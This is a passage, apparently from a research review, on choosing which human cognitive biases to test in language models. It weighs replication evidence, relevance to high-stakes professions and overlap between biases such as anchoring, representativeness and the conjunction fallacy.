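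In both projects, the size of a result depended far more on the effect under study than on where the data came from. In Many Labs 1, it made little difference whether people took part in a laboratory or online, in the United States or abroad. These findings weaken the common defence that an effect failed to replicate because the new participants or their surroundings were different, though that may be true in any one case.

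The projects cover only part of any list of biases for language models. Of the eight biases that Knipper and colleagues chose, the 41 effects include anchoring, framing and overattribution, but not availability, confirmation bias, interpretation bias, loss aversion or representativeness. The absence of these five is not evidence against them, because the organisers looked for short experiments that would run in a web browser, mostly with two conditions. But a team that relied on these projects alone could not defend choosing them. False consensus and less-is-better replicated at or above their original size, yet each appears on at most one of the seven lists that researchers have used for models.

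In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory questions about risky choices in 19 countries and found most of the original patterns, though often in weaker form. Each of those questions involves either gains or losses, but the loss-aversion item from Knipper and colleagues combines a possible gain and a possible loss in one gamble, so the replication does not directly cover it.

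### When the published studies and the repeats disagree

When no one has repeated a study on a large scale, researchers often turn to meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies into one estimate. If journals published mainly studies that found the effect, the estimate will be too high. Statisticians try to correct for this by looking for signs of missing studies, such as small studies that report larger effects than big ones.

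*Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examines 15 psychological effects that had been studied in both ways. The meta-analyses estimated effects about three times as large as the replications did. Correcting for publication bias did not close the gap, and the paper concludes that the correction methods do not work well enough.

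Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed about the cause. They assumed the worst case, that every significant result in the expected direction might have been published because of bias, and excluded all of those results. In 13 meta-analyses where this was possible, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In 62% of them, the remaining effect was still larger than the multi-laboratory estimate.

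Their alternative explanation is that details of method matter. A team that studies one effect for years adapts its materials to its own participants, while a many-laboratory project uses the same materials everywhere. Two of the researchers had seen this in their own work on how people learn categories. Their first replication of another team's experiment found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed several small differences in method, the effect rose to 0.71.

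Despite this disagreement, a team can use meta-analyses to decide which effects are the better candidates, as long as it does not treat their estimates as the sizes of the effects in people. Across the 15 effects, the two kinds of estimate had a correlation of 0.72, so an effect that looks strong in a meta-analysis usually also looks strong in a large replication.

### Two kinds of anchoring

Anchoring is on all seven lists and has some of the strongest evidence in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average at 0.825 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. The average remains large after corrections for publication bias. But the results vary widely, and the evidence suggests the effect is smaller or absent under several conditions, including incidental anchoring, where the number is present in the surroundings but participants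 aren't asked about it.

Critcher and Gilovich (2008), in *Incidental environmental anchors*, reported that such numbers do affect judgement. In one of their three studies, 207 people predicted how much of a new phone's sales would be in the United States and how much in Europe. Those who read that the phone was called the P97 predicted an average of 58.1% for the United States, compared with 51.9% among those who read that it was called the P17. In another study, the number was on a football player's jersey.

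When Klein and colleagues repeated the phone study in Many Labs 2 with 6,826 people, the averages were 49.9% and 49.0%. A sample that large would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the original. Critcher and Gilovich had used paper because they thought the number keys on a keyboard might act as anchors, so 11 sites repeated the study on paper. At those sites, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction to the original effect.

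Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three more studies with the same basic method, on questions such as what people would pay for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 or Studio 17. They found no significant effect of incidental numbers, but they did find strong anchoring with the classic method, in which people compare a quantity with the anchor before estimating it. They concluded that anchoring requires a person to think explicitly about the anchor.

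The earlier literature on incidental anchors also shows how a correction can go wrong. A meta-analysis of this effect in the comparison by Kvarven and colleagues had a corrected estimate of 0.40, ten times the result of the large replication. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a 2021 post on the Replication Index blog, recoded the same studies by the main test each had used to claim the effect, added a new study, and got a corrected estimate close to zero. The published studies had succeeded 73% of the time, but the blog's model estimated that only about 6% of all tests of the effect would succeed, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. One exception was a study of 1,477 classic-car auction sales, in which the price of the previous car had a small effect on the price of the next, but bidders pay attention to prices, so the previous price was hardly an incidental anchor.

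Some anchoring experiments fall between these two kinds. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2008) describe "basic anchoring", in which people attend to a number that nobody links to the later question. They call such effects fragile but say that researchers have replicated them several times. They also describe an experiment in which an absurd anchor of 558 degrees influenced people's estimates of the average temperature in San Francisco.

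These differences matter for the items that researchers give to models. Malberg and colleagues' budget item, which asks about 87%, follows the classic method. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, then asks how many people live in Florida. The number is prominent and on a related subject, but the model never has to compare it with the answer. Xiao and Yu's reordered search results contain no number. The average of 0.825 supports the first of these tests much better than the other two, although all three are called "anchoring".

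Even strong evidence can support something slightly different from the bias a researcher has in mind. Many Labs 1 left out the comparison question and gave participants the anchor as information before asking for the estimate. Participants could reasonably have taken that information as a hint, so part of the large shift may have been sensible. A random number gives no such hint, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* lists random numbers among the conditions with weaker effects. The anchoring tests in which a shift is most clearly an error therefore do not have the most dependable human results.

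### The gambler's fallacy and the hot hand

Ayton and Fischer's 2004 paper is a poor source for Knipper and colleagues to cite on biases that have not replicated well, because it does not report a failure to replicate either the gambler's fallacy or the hot-hand fallacy. In its first experiment, people who played a roulette game expected a colour to be less likely after a run of that colour, which is the gambler's fallacy. The same people expected a run of their own correct guesses to continue, as in the hot-hand fallacy. Ayton and Fischer disagreed with earlier researchers about why people have these two opposite expectations.

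A form of the gambler's fallacy also replicated well ten years later, in Many Labs 1. Participants imagined walking into a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. Some saw three sixes and others saw two sixes and a three. They then guessed how many times the man had rolled before they came in. The rolls are independent, so the one they saw was no evidence of how many came before it. Yet people who saw three sixes guessed a higher number, as if such a rare result must have taken many attempts. The effect size was 0.61, close to the original 0.69, and the result was significant at 83% of the sites.

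This experiment tested judgments about the past, while the familiar form of the fallacy concerns the next roll or spin, so the replication does not show that every version replicates. But it does mean that poor replication is not a good reason to exclude the gambler's fallacy as a whole. A team might still exclude it as a special case of representativeness, but that is a separate criterion and needs its own evidence.

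In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky examined basketball players' shots and found no sign that players were more likely to score after a run of hits. Fans and players believed in this "hot hand", and psychologists came to treat the belief as a standard example of seeing patterns in chance. In 2018, Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the usual way of analysing such data is biased.

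The bias is easiest to see with three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, we can calculate what share of the flips straight after a head are also heads.

| Sequence | Flips straight after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |
| TTH | none | – |
| TTT | none | – |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have a share to calculate. The average share across those six is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Most people expect 50%, because each flip is independent of the ones before it.

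The coin is fair. Of the eight flips in the table that come after a head, four are heads. But averaging across sequences gives each one equal weight, however many such flips it contains. The two heads in HHH together count only as much as the single tail in HTT, so sequences in which heads cluster have too little influence on the average.

The same thing happens when a researcher calculates each player's success rate after a run of hits and then averages the players. A player whose shots were as random as coin flips would seem, on average, to do worse after a run of hits. So if the calculation shows players doing equally well after hits and after misses, that is a sign of a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias and reached the opposite conclusion to the 1985 study.

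It was never in doubt that people believe in hot hands, but the claim that this belief is wrong failed. More replications would not have revealed the mistake, because a successful replication shows only that people will give the same answers again, not whether those answers are errors. A researcher testing a language model can avoid this problem by asking about coins or dice, where the chances are known, instead of about athletes.

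### How much evidence is enough

No source gives a threshold, but the evidence supports requiring at least one preregistered direct replication, in the same paradigm as the team's test items, before a team claims that a model shares a human bias. The replication should have had enough participants to detect an effect much smaller than the original, since the median effect in Many Labs 2 fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. If there is no such replication, a meta-analysis corrected for publication bias is a weaker substitute. A paradigm that has failed in a large replication should not count, even if another paradigm with the same name has succeeded.

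Checking whether an effect has replicated need not take long for the better-known experiments. For example, FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, has a replication atlas with an entry for Critcher and Gilovich's paper *Incidental environmental anchors*. The entry lists the repeats by Klein and by Shanks and marks both as failures. A team could attach a record like this to each bias it chooses.

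An effect that meets this threshold may still be unsuitable for ranking models. Replication establishes a difference between the averages of two groups, while a ranking needs a reliable score for each individual. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 estimates people made after seeing an anchor. They found that researchers cannot reliably measure how susceptible a particular person is, even though anchoring is among the most dependable effects in groups. Scores for models might be more reliable, because a model can answer thousands of items, but a team would have to check whether the models keep the same order on a second set of items.

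### Effects that people do not show

One objection to using human replication as a criterion at all is that a model could have a weakness that people lack. A person may barely notice that a phone is called the P97, but a language model processes every part of its prompt, including the 97. The failure of incidental anchoring in people therefore doesn't guarantee that a model would ignore the number. If the model's sales forecast changed with the name, the forecast would be unreliable regardless of what people do.

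The usual reply is that such a result is hard to interpret without a human benchmark. The signed bias score depends on knowing which way people's answers shift, and in this case they do not shift. A score of zero could mean either that the model is not susceptible to the effect or that the item is too weak to reveal it, and testing the item on people would not show which.

This reply is right about claims that a model has a human bias, but it does not rule out other tests. Huang and colleagues compared how often models preferred the first-listed answer with the rate expected by chance, so they needed no human data to show that something was wrong. A team can test incidental numbers similarly, by comparing how much a model's answers shift between P97 and P17 with how much they shift between two names that contain no number. It should report the result as sensitivity to irrelevant details,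 separately from its results on biases taken from psychology.

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence about how often models show effects that people do not. The team gave four models from 2024, GPT-4o and three small open models, 14 text-only experiments from Many Labs 2. Nine had replicated in people and five had not. For each experimental set-up, the team collected 1,000 answers from a model and applied the same statistical tests as in the human study. They counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction that the experiment would replicate in people.

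The team hoped that models could help psychologists decide which studies to repeat. It measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that were right) and recall (the share of replicable experiments that the model identified). The best of the main results was 0.77, for Mistral 7B, slightly below the 0.78 that someone would score by predicting that all 14 experiments would replicate.

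Mistral compares slightly better when judged by its number of correct predictions. Only 11 of the experiments gave usable answers at that setting, and its scores imply that it was right about eight of them, while always predicting success would have been right about seven. At its best setting, GPT-4o made six correct predictions out of ten, one fewer than always predicting success. On these figures, models are not a substitute for repeating a study on people.

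The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the overall score. The models missed replicable effects more often than they showed unreplicable ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, showed at most half of the effects that had replicated in people. At three of the four temperatures it showed none of the effects that had failed to replicate, and at the fourth it showed one. This suggests that effects found only in models may be uncommon among psychology experiments, although five experiments that failed to replicate are far too few to be sure, and some of the results may have been in the models' training data. The results also mean that even a very dependable human effect may not appear in a model.

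Some effects changed direction with the temperature setting. People consistently rate the giver of an expensive scarf as more generous than the giver of a cheap coat that cost more than the scarf. Mistral showed a significant effect in that direction at one temperature and in the opposite direction at another. GPT-4o and Llama showed the same kind of reversal in the experiment on tempting fate.

Low temperatures also distorted the effect sizes. Cohen's d divides by the spread of the answers, which is very small when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. At the two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects larger than 4, and one of 21.6. The strongest anchoring result in Many Labs 1 was 2.42. A tiny shift can produce an effect of 21.6 if the answers hardly vary, so the figure doesn't mean the model was nine times as biased as those people. To compare a model with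 the human results, a researcher should look at how far the answers moved on the original scale, in percentage points, dollars or miles.

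## How is relevance to high-stakes judgement established?

An effect can replicate reliably in laboratories and still make little difference to a diagnosis or a prison sentence. Knipper and colleagues therefore also want biases that are common in critical decisions, and Malberg and colleagues counted publications to find the biases most relevant to managers. A "relevant" bias can be at least three things: one that people often write about, one that often occurs in professional decisions, or one that does a lot of harm when it occurs.

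These can produce different rankings. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 treatment decisions a month, and researchers somehow know the following about three biases.

| Bias | Published studies | Decisions affected per month | Cost per affected decision | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| B | 20 | 200 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| C | 5 | 20 | $20,000 | $400,000 |

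Bias A has the most publications, B occurs most often and C costs the most. A team that could test only one bias and chose it from the literature would pick A, missing the two that cost the hospital more. C is rare, and if it affected 4 decisions a month instead of 20, its total cost would fall to $80,000, the lowest of the three. A ranking by harm therefore needs good data on frequency as well as cost.

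### What the medical reviews counted

Knipper and colleagues cite a medical review for their claim about which biases are common. The review, *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016), searched two databases for studies in which physicians worked through written or real cases. It included 20 studies, which covered 6,810 physicians and 19 biases. Framing and overconfidence were studied most, with five studies each.

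A count of studies does not show how often doctors commit these biases, and the studies' estimates vary widely. In the three studies that covered the most biases, the reported rate ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% for anchoring and from 7.8% to 75.6% for availability bias. Some researchers counted affected doctors and others counted affected cases. The highest rates come from narratives by 41 trainee doctors, where the researchers had to infer each bias from the trainees' comments.

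Identifying the biases behind a decision is unreliable when the outcome is known. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) describes an experiment in which 37 physicians read eight cases and listed the biases they saw. They found an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, about twice the 1.75 they found when it implied a correct one.

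Saposnik and colleagues conclude that the true prevalence of cognitive biases in medical decisions "remains unknown", so their review is weak support for a claim about which biases are most common.

There is even less evidence on harm. Only two of the twenty studies tracked patient outcomes, and both measured doctors' tolerance of uncertainty, a personality trait. In one, severe bleeding after birth was more common among patients of obstetricians with a higher tolerance of ambiguity (9.7% against 6.5%).

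Other studies link biases to diagnostic errors, but the link can partly come from how a bias is defined. In a study of 71 pathologists and trainees, biases occurred in 52% of the incorrect diagnoses and 21% of the correct ones. However, a correct diagnosis could never count as showing availability bias because, as Berthet explains, the software recorded that bias only when someone got a case wrong by repeating the correct diagnosis of the two cases before it.

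A larger review, *Cognitive biases and heuristics in medical decision making* (2015) by Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Heather Krieger, covers 213 studies of patients and medical personnel. Most of the studies (77%) used hypothetical cases, and only 34% looked at medical personnel. Framing in terms of gains and losses was by far the most studied bias, with 72 studies. According to Berthet's summary, 28 of those studies confirmed the effect, 28 found it only in a subgroup, and 16 did not find it.

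A larger share of studies supported two less studied biases. Relative risk bias means preferring a treatment more strongly when its benefit is stated as a proportion ("halves the risk") than as an absolute change ("from 2% to 1%"). Of 29 studies, 25 supported it. Omission bias means preferring harm caused by doing nothing over equal or smaller harm caused by acting, and 14 of 18 studies supported it. Neither is among Knipper and colleagues' eight biases, although relative risk bias could count as a kind of framing.

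### Fields with other kinds of evidence

Berthet reviewed 79 articles to compare cognitive biases among professionals in medicine, management, finance and law, the four fields with the most publications on the subject. Overconfidence recurred most often across the four. The quality of the evidence differed by field, because researchers in medicine and law rely mostly on hypothetical cases, while researchers in finance can use records of real trades.

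Records of real decisions come closest to measuring harm. Among 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker, the average annual return was 16.4%, but the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Researchers attribute much of this excess trading to overconfidence. People may trade for other reasons too, but the gap of five percentage points a year was measured in real accounts.

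Finance also offers a direct measure of overconfidence. In surveys between 2001 and 2011, finance executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock-market return. The actual return fell within those ranges only 36.3% of the time.

In an experiment on anchoring, judges read about a serious injury and decided how much compensation to award. Those who first ruled on whether the claim met a $75,000 minimum awarded an average of $882,000, while the other judges awarded an average of $1,249,000. A difference of $367,000 would matter greatly to a real claimant, but the case was hypothetical, so the experiment does not show that the effect occurs in court. Real cases have opposing lawyers and give judges more time, which might reduce the effect or leave it unchanged.

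The way people work through a decision can change how much a bias affects it. In an experiment on business strategy, 45.5% of management students chose the safer option when the description emphasised gains, compared with 9% when it emphasised losses. When students first drew a diagram of the causes involved, the figure was 36.4% under both descriptions. Senior bank managers showed the same pattern. A bias that appears in a quick questionnaire may therefore do little harm in an organisation that makes people analyse a problem before they decide.

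*Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) comes closest to combining frequency and harm. It lists the biases Flyvbjerg considers most common and most directly damaging to projects, including optimism, overconfidence, anchoring and escalation of commitment. The ranking is based on his expert judgement rather than a count. Its first entry is strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs to get a project approved, and this is not a cognitive bias.

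That entry shows a difficulty with using outcomes as evidence. Flyvbjerg has data on 2,062 projects, but a cost overrun alone isn't enough to identify its cause. In 2003, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained such overruns mainly by optimism, while Flyvbjerg explained them by deliberate deception. He and Kahneman later agreed that both contribute, and that deception probably dominates when the stakes and political pressure are high. Counting every overrun as the result of a cognitive bias would therefore overestimate the harm that biases do.

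### The Sirius programme

For the four abilities that matter in high-stakes work, Knipper and colleagues rely on research for the US intelligence agencies. The agencies' research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), set up a programme called Sirius to develop video games that would train analysts to recognise and resist biases. In a notice to potential applicants, IARPA (2011) had already chosen six:

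- confirmation bias
- fundamental attribution error (overattribution)
- bias blind spot, the belief that one is less biased than one's peers
- anchoring
- representativeness
- projection bias, the assumption that other people share one's feelings, thoughts and values

IARPA said it chose these biases because they "commonly affect all types of intelligence analysis". The notice contains no figures on how often analysts show them and no explanation of why IARPA left out other biases, such as overconfidence.

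*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), which tested some of the training, gives a fuller justification. It matches the six biases to analysts' tasks: assessing evidence that may be false, inferring causes, explaining the behaviour of people and nations, estimating probabilities, and evaluating their own and others' analyses. It also quotes a 2005 report to the US president, which found that analysts had discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. This is a striking example of confirmation bias causing harm, but it is only one case and provides no evidence about the other five biases.

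For the wider claim, they cite a 1999 review by Richards Heuer. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* explains that Heuer took many of the biases he discussed from laboratory research on heuristics and argued that they could distort intelligence work. The case for relevance therefore began as an inference from experiments to the profession. A 2024 paper, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, still describes analysts' reliance on mental shortcuts as something critics have suggested.

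Morewedge and colleagues ran two experiments, each on three of the biases. Participants took a bias test, then either played a game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video, and took another version of the test straight afterwards. They took a third version online 8 or 12 weeks later. The table compares the average reductions in bias with the targets that the programme's manager, Rita Bush, set out in *SIRIUS Overview*.

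| Biases | Test | Game | Video | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot, confirmation, overattribution | Same day | 46.3% | 18.6% | 50% |
| | After 8 weeks | 34.8% | 20.1% | 35% |
| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Same day | 31.9% | 25.7% | 75% |
| | After 12 weeks | 23.6% | 19.2% | 65% |

The first game almost met its targets, but the second fell far short. The first also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it did not cover. But neither experiment had an untrained group, so practice with the tests may explain part of the improvement.

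The participants were volunteers from Pittsburgh (243 in the first experiment and 238 in the second), not a sample of intelligence analysts. The results are good evidence that training can reduce these biases on a test, but they are not evidence that these six matter most in intelligence work, because IARPA assumed that from the start.

Another committee with a similar purpose chose a different set of biases. The National Academies' *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015), on assessing US military recruits, lists confirmation bias, anchoring, overconfidence, sunk cost and availability as broadly relevant. Only confirmation bias and anchoring are among the Sirius six.

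### Do the eight biases follow from their sources?

Knipper and colleagues cite the two medical reviews, Flyvbjerg, and Morewedge and colleagues to explain their selection. The table shows which of the eight biases each source names as a bias in its field, and includes two biases they left out. The medical column for Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger combines Berthet's summary with a list of 17 biases from an earlier stage of their review, Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger (2012), *Biases and Heuristics in Medical Decision-Making*. Base-rate neglect counts as representativeness.

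| Bias | Saposnik and colleagues | Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger | Flyvbjerg | Morewedge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Representativeness | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Availability | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Confirmation bias | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Framing | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Loss aversion | | ✓ | | |
| Overattribution | | | | ✓ |
| Interpretation bias | | | | |
| *Left out:* overconfidence | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
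| *Left out:* sunk cost | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

The sources support the relevance of anchoring and representativeness well, that of availability and confirmation bias fairly well, and that of framing, loss aversion, overattribution and interpretation bias less well. Overconfidence and sunk cost each appear in three of the four sources, more than any of those last four biases.

The absence of overconfidence is especially hard to justify by relevance. Overconfidence ties with framing as the most studied bias in the review that Knipper and colleagues cite on which biases are common. They may have left it out because detecting it involves comparing stated confidence with accuracy over many questions, while they classify each answer on its own.

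Knipper and colleagues' summary of the four abilities also makes the gap harder to notice, because it omits a further task that Morewedge and colleagues list, evaluating one's own and others' analyses. Overconfidence and the bias blind spot both interfere directly with that task.

Interpretation bias appears in none of the four sources. Knipper and colleagues define it using a 1994 paper by Andrew Mathews and Colin MacLeod, psychologists who study anxiety and other emotional disorders. Researchers in that field are concerned that some people habitually see threats in ambiguous events. *Addressing Cognitive Bias in Adolescents with Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, for example, describes a game that trains young people to find harmless explanations for what happens at lunch or on the school bus. Knipper and colleagues' scenario about laughter in a room closely resembles these situations.

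There is still a reasonable argument for including it, because a model that sorts complaints or reports of threats has to judge what people meant, and attributing intent is one of the four abilities. But this argument needs evidence from that kind of sorting, which research on anxious people does not provide.

A bias that matters in high-stakes judgement can lose that relevance when researchers turn it into a test item. One of Knipper and colleagues' prompts for representativeness asks whether casually dressed Benjamin or formally dressed James is more likely to be a photographer, or whether it could be either. The model Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin, citing his baggy designer shirt and tattoos. That answer may reflect stereotyping, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would misread a biopsy because the sample resembled a typical case.

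### What a publication count measures

The medical figures on framing show why the number of publications on a bias is a poor measure of how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Researchers can study framing with two versions of a questionnaire, whereas a study of harm needs trading records or months of follow-up with patients. Biases that are easier to study therefore tend to have more publications, whether or not they matter more.

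Funding can have the same effect. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found 17 experiments in which researchers checked the effects of training to reduce bias at least two weeks later or in a new setting. Each of the six Sirius biases appeared in four to ten of the experiments, while eight other biases, including framing and overconfidence, appeared in one each. Many of the experiments tested games on the same groups of biases as Sirius, with the same follow-up intervals of 8 and 12 weeks, so IARPA's choice in 2011 probably explains much of the pattern. Knipper and colleagues cite this review as evidence that only a core subset of biases is relevant to work on reducing bias.

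A low count can mean only that nobody has looked. Saposnik and colleagues found no qualifying study of hindsight bias in physicians, although they consider it relevant. Legal researchers have studied it extensively, because courts must decide whether a defendant should have foreseen an accident that has already happened. Hindsight bias would therefore rank near the bottom in a medical count and near the top in a legal one.

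Researchers could ask practitioners instead. In *Cognitive biases as interrupters in evidence based practice decision-making*, 149 leaders in health libraries reported which biases most affected their colleagues' decisions. Status quo bias came first, with 42%, followed by sunk cost with 32%, while only 13% named anchoring. These figures may reflect how visible each bias is as much as how common it is, because a colleague's refusal to change a routine is much easier to notice than the effect of a number on someone's estimate.

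Publication counts can help narrow a long list to biases that are practical to study. A bias with many studies usually has an established paradigm and a record of successes and failures, which help a team write a good test. However, it would be misleading to present the narrowed list as a ranking by importance.

### When a model does the work

Even perfect data on human professionals would not settle which biases matter in a model. The harm from a bias depends on three quantities:

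harm = situations that invite the bias × share of them that lead to a biased decision × cost of each biased decision

A model that takes over a professional's job faces roughly the same situations but may respond to them quite differently. In the invented hospital, suppose bias A could arise in 500 decisions and doctors show it in 10% of them, or 50, while bias B could arise in 400 and doctors show it in half, or 200. With doctors deciding, B costs more than A. If a model replaces them and shows A 60% of the time and B 5% of the time, A costs $600,000 a month and B only $20,000.

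Knipper and colleagues' results show that differences this large are possible. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer to fewer than 1% of the prompts testing confirmation bias, the bias in the Iraq example, but to 47% of those testing representativeness. The confirmation bias prompts are much simpler than an intelligence file, so the low figure does not rule out confirmation bias in harder cases.

The harm each decision can cause also depends on the model's role. When a model advises, a person can reject a bad answer, but the advice may bias that person. Berthet describes research in which a prosecutor's demand influenced judges' sentences even when the demand had been determined by throwing dice. A sentence suggested by a model could influence judges in the same way, so a team testing a legal adviser should test how accurate its figures are and whether it admits uncertainty, because overconfidence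 can discourage the judge from checking.

A company that screens every job application with one model may get no second opinion. It also loses some of the variety that many recruiters would provide, because people differ in their biases. In one study of investors, for example, a fifth showed either no disposition effect or the reverse of it. Overattribution is an obvious bias to test in a screening model, since applications often contain gaps or lapses that circumstances could explain. Sunk cost is less relevant, because the model has invested nothing in an application it has just received. A model that searches should be tested for a different set of biases, such as Xiao and Yu's choice of anchoring, sunk cost and confirmation bias.

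### General lists and lists for one field

Saposnik and colleagues argue that findings may not transfer even from one branch of medicine to another, because the decisions require different abilities and allow different amounts of time. They recommend studying each discipline separately. Berthet likewise calls for tests with items drawn from the profession being studied, and cites one that uses 22 medical scenarios to measure ten biases in doctors.

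Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. A general test would make them look worse at their job than they are. Lists for one field can also include biases that general lists tend to miss, such as premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early). *Clarifying the muddle*, a paper on classifying biases in medicine, notes that a major report on diagnosis named premature closure, anchoring and availability as key sources of error.

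The main argument for a general list is that developers release one model for thousands of uses and cannot test it separately for every profession. A shared list also lets researchers compare models. Some biases appear across fields. Physicians, like patients, change their preferences between treatments when outcomes are given as mortality rates instead of survival rates. The professional evidence behind lists for one field also consists largely of hypothetical cases and low-quality studies, so a specialised list can look better founded than it is.

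A short common list of biases, with additions for each use, would keep most of the benefits of both a common list and separate lists. Anchoring and representativeness are the best-supported candidates for the common part, since all four of Knipper and colleagues' sources name them. A team testing a model for hospitals could then add overconfidence, omission bias and relative risk bias, and write all the items as cases a doctor would recognise. For each bias, the team should state whether the evidence concerns how often it appears in publications, how often it occurs or how much harm it does, so that a hospital can replace the team's assumptions with its own records.

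## When is a bias only a special case of a broader mechanism?

A list of biases can also shrink if several entries have the same cause. Knipper and colleagues exclude any bias that may be a specific effect of a broader mechanism. To support this, they cite *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which traces the conjunction fallacy mainly to representativeness. Representativeness is already among the eight biases, so the conjunction fallacy seems to need no separate test.

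### The conjunction fallacy

The best-known example concerns an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer, which 85% of them chose, cannot be right. For any two statements A and B,

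P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

because P(B given A) is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 80% of bank tellers like her are feminists, she has a 4% chance of being both. Even if all such bank tellers were feminists, the two probabilities would only be equal.

Another 88 students ranked eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class. Most (85%) put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That order is sensible for resemblance, because adding a detail that fits Linda improves the match, even though it cannot raise the probability. Yet people who ranked the statements by probability gave almost the same order, and the two sets of average ranks had a correlation of 0.98.

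Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the error easier to notice.

| Task | Participants | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements, including the two critical ones | 88 students with no training in statistics | 89% |
| Rank the same eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 students with no training in statistics | 85% |
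| Rate both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 students with no training in statistics | 57% |
| Choose which of the two to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 students with no training in statistics | 56% |
| Rate the two statements | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics helped when the two statements stood side by side, but not when they were part of a longer list. Medical expertise did not help much. Practising doctors ranked patients' possible symptoms by likelihood, for example those of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs. On average, 91% judged an unusual symptom together with a typical one to be more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

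Some critics doubt that the Linda answer is an error, since people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist." A dice game avoids that ambiguity. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one appears too, so the shorter one is the better bet. But the longer one has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

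Conjunction errors can come from availability as well as representativeness. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first type is also of the second type, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the first and 4.7 for the second. Words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily, so availability explains this error. A team that drops the conjunction fallacy as a special case would have to say which mechanism it is a special case of, and the answer depends on the test item.

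### Answering an easier question

The same reasoning can merge biases that most lists keep separate. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first printed in 2002, propose that many biases come from attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a difficult judgment judges something related that comes to mind more readily, without noticing the switch. Kahneman (2018), in the published text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, gives the example of someone who has to estimate how many long-distance relationships end within a year and may instead judge how easily examples of break-ups come to mind. On this account, availability and representativeness are two cases of one process. Anchoring remains separate, because an anchor makes a particular answer come to mind without replacing the question.

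Kahneman uses one form of substitution to explain a group of errors. Some quantities behave like sums, such as the total pain of a medical procedure or the value of saving a number of birds. People tend to judge them by a typical case, which behaves like an average. Making the set larger changes the sum but may not change the average, so people neglect size. In one study, households would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, patients rated a painful examination that lasted from 4 to 66 minutes, and their overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with its length. Base-rate neglect fits the same pattern, because people judge how well someone matches a typical engineer and neglect how many engineers there are.

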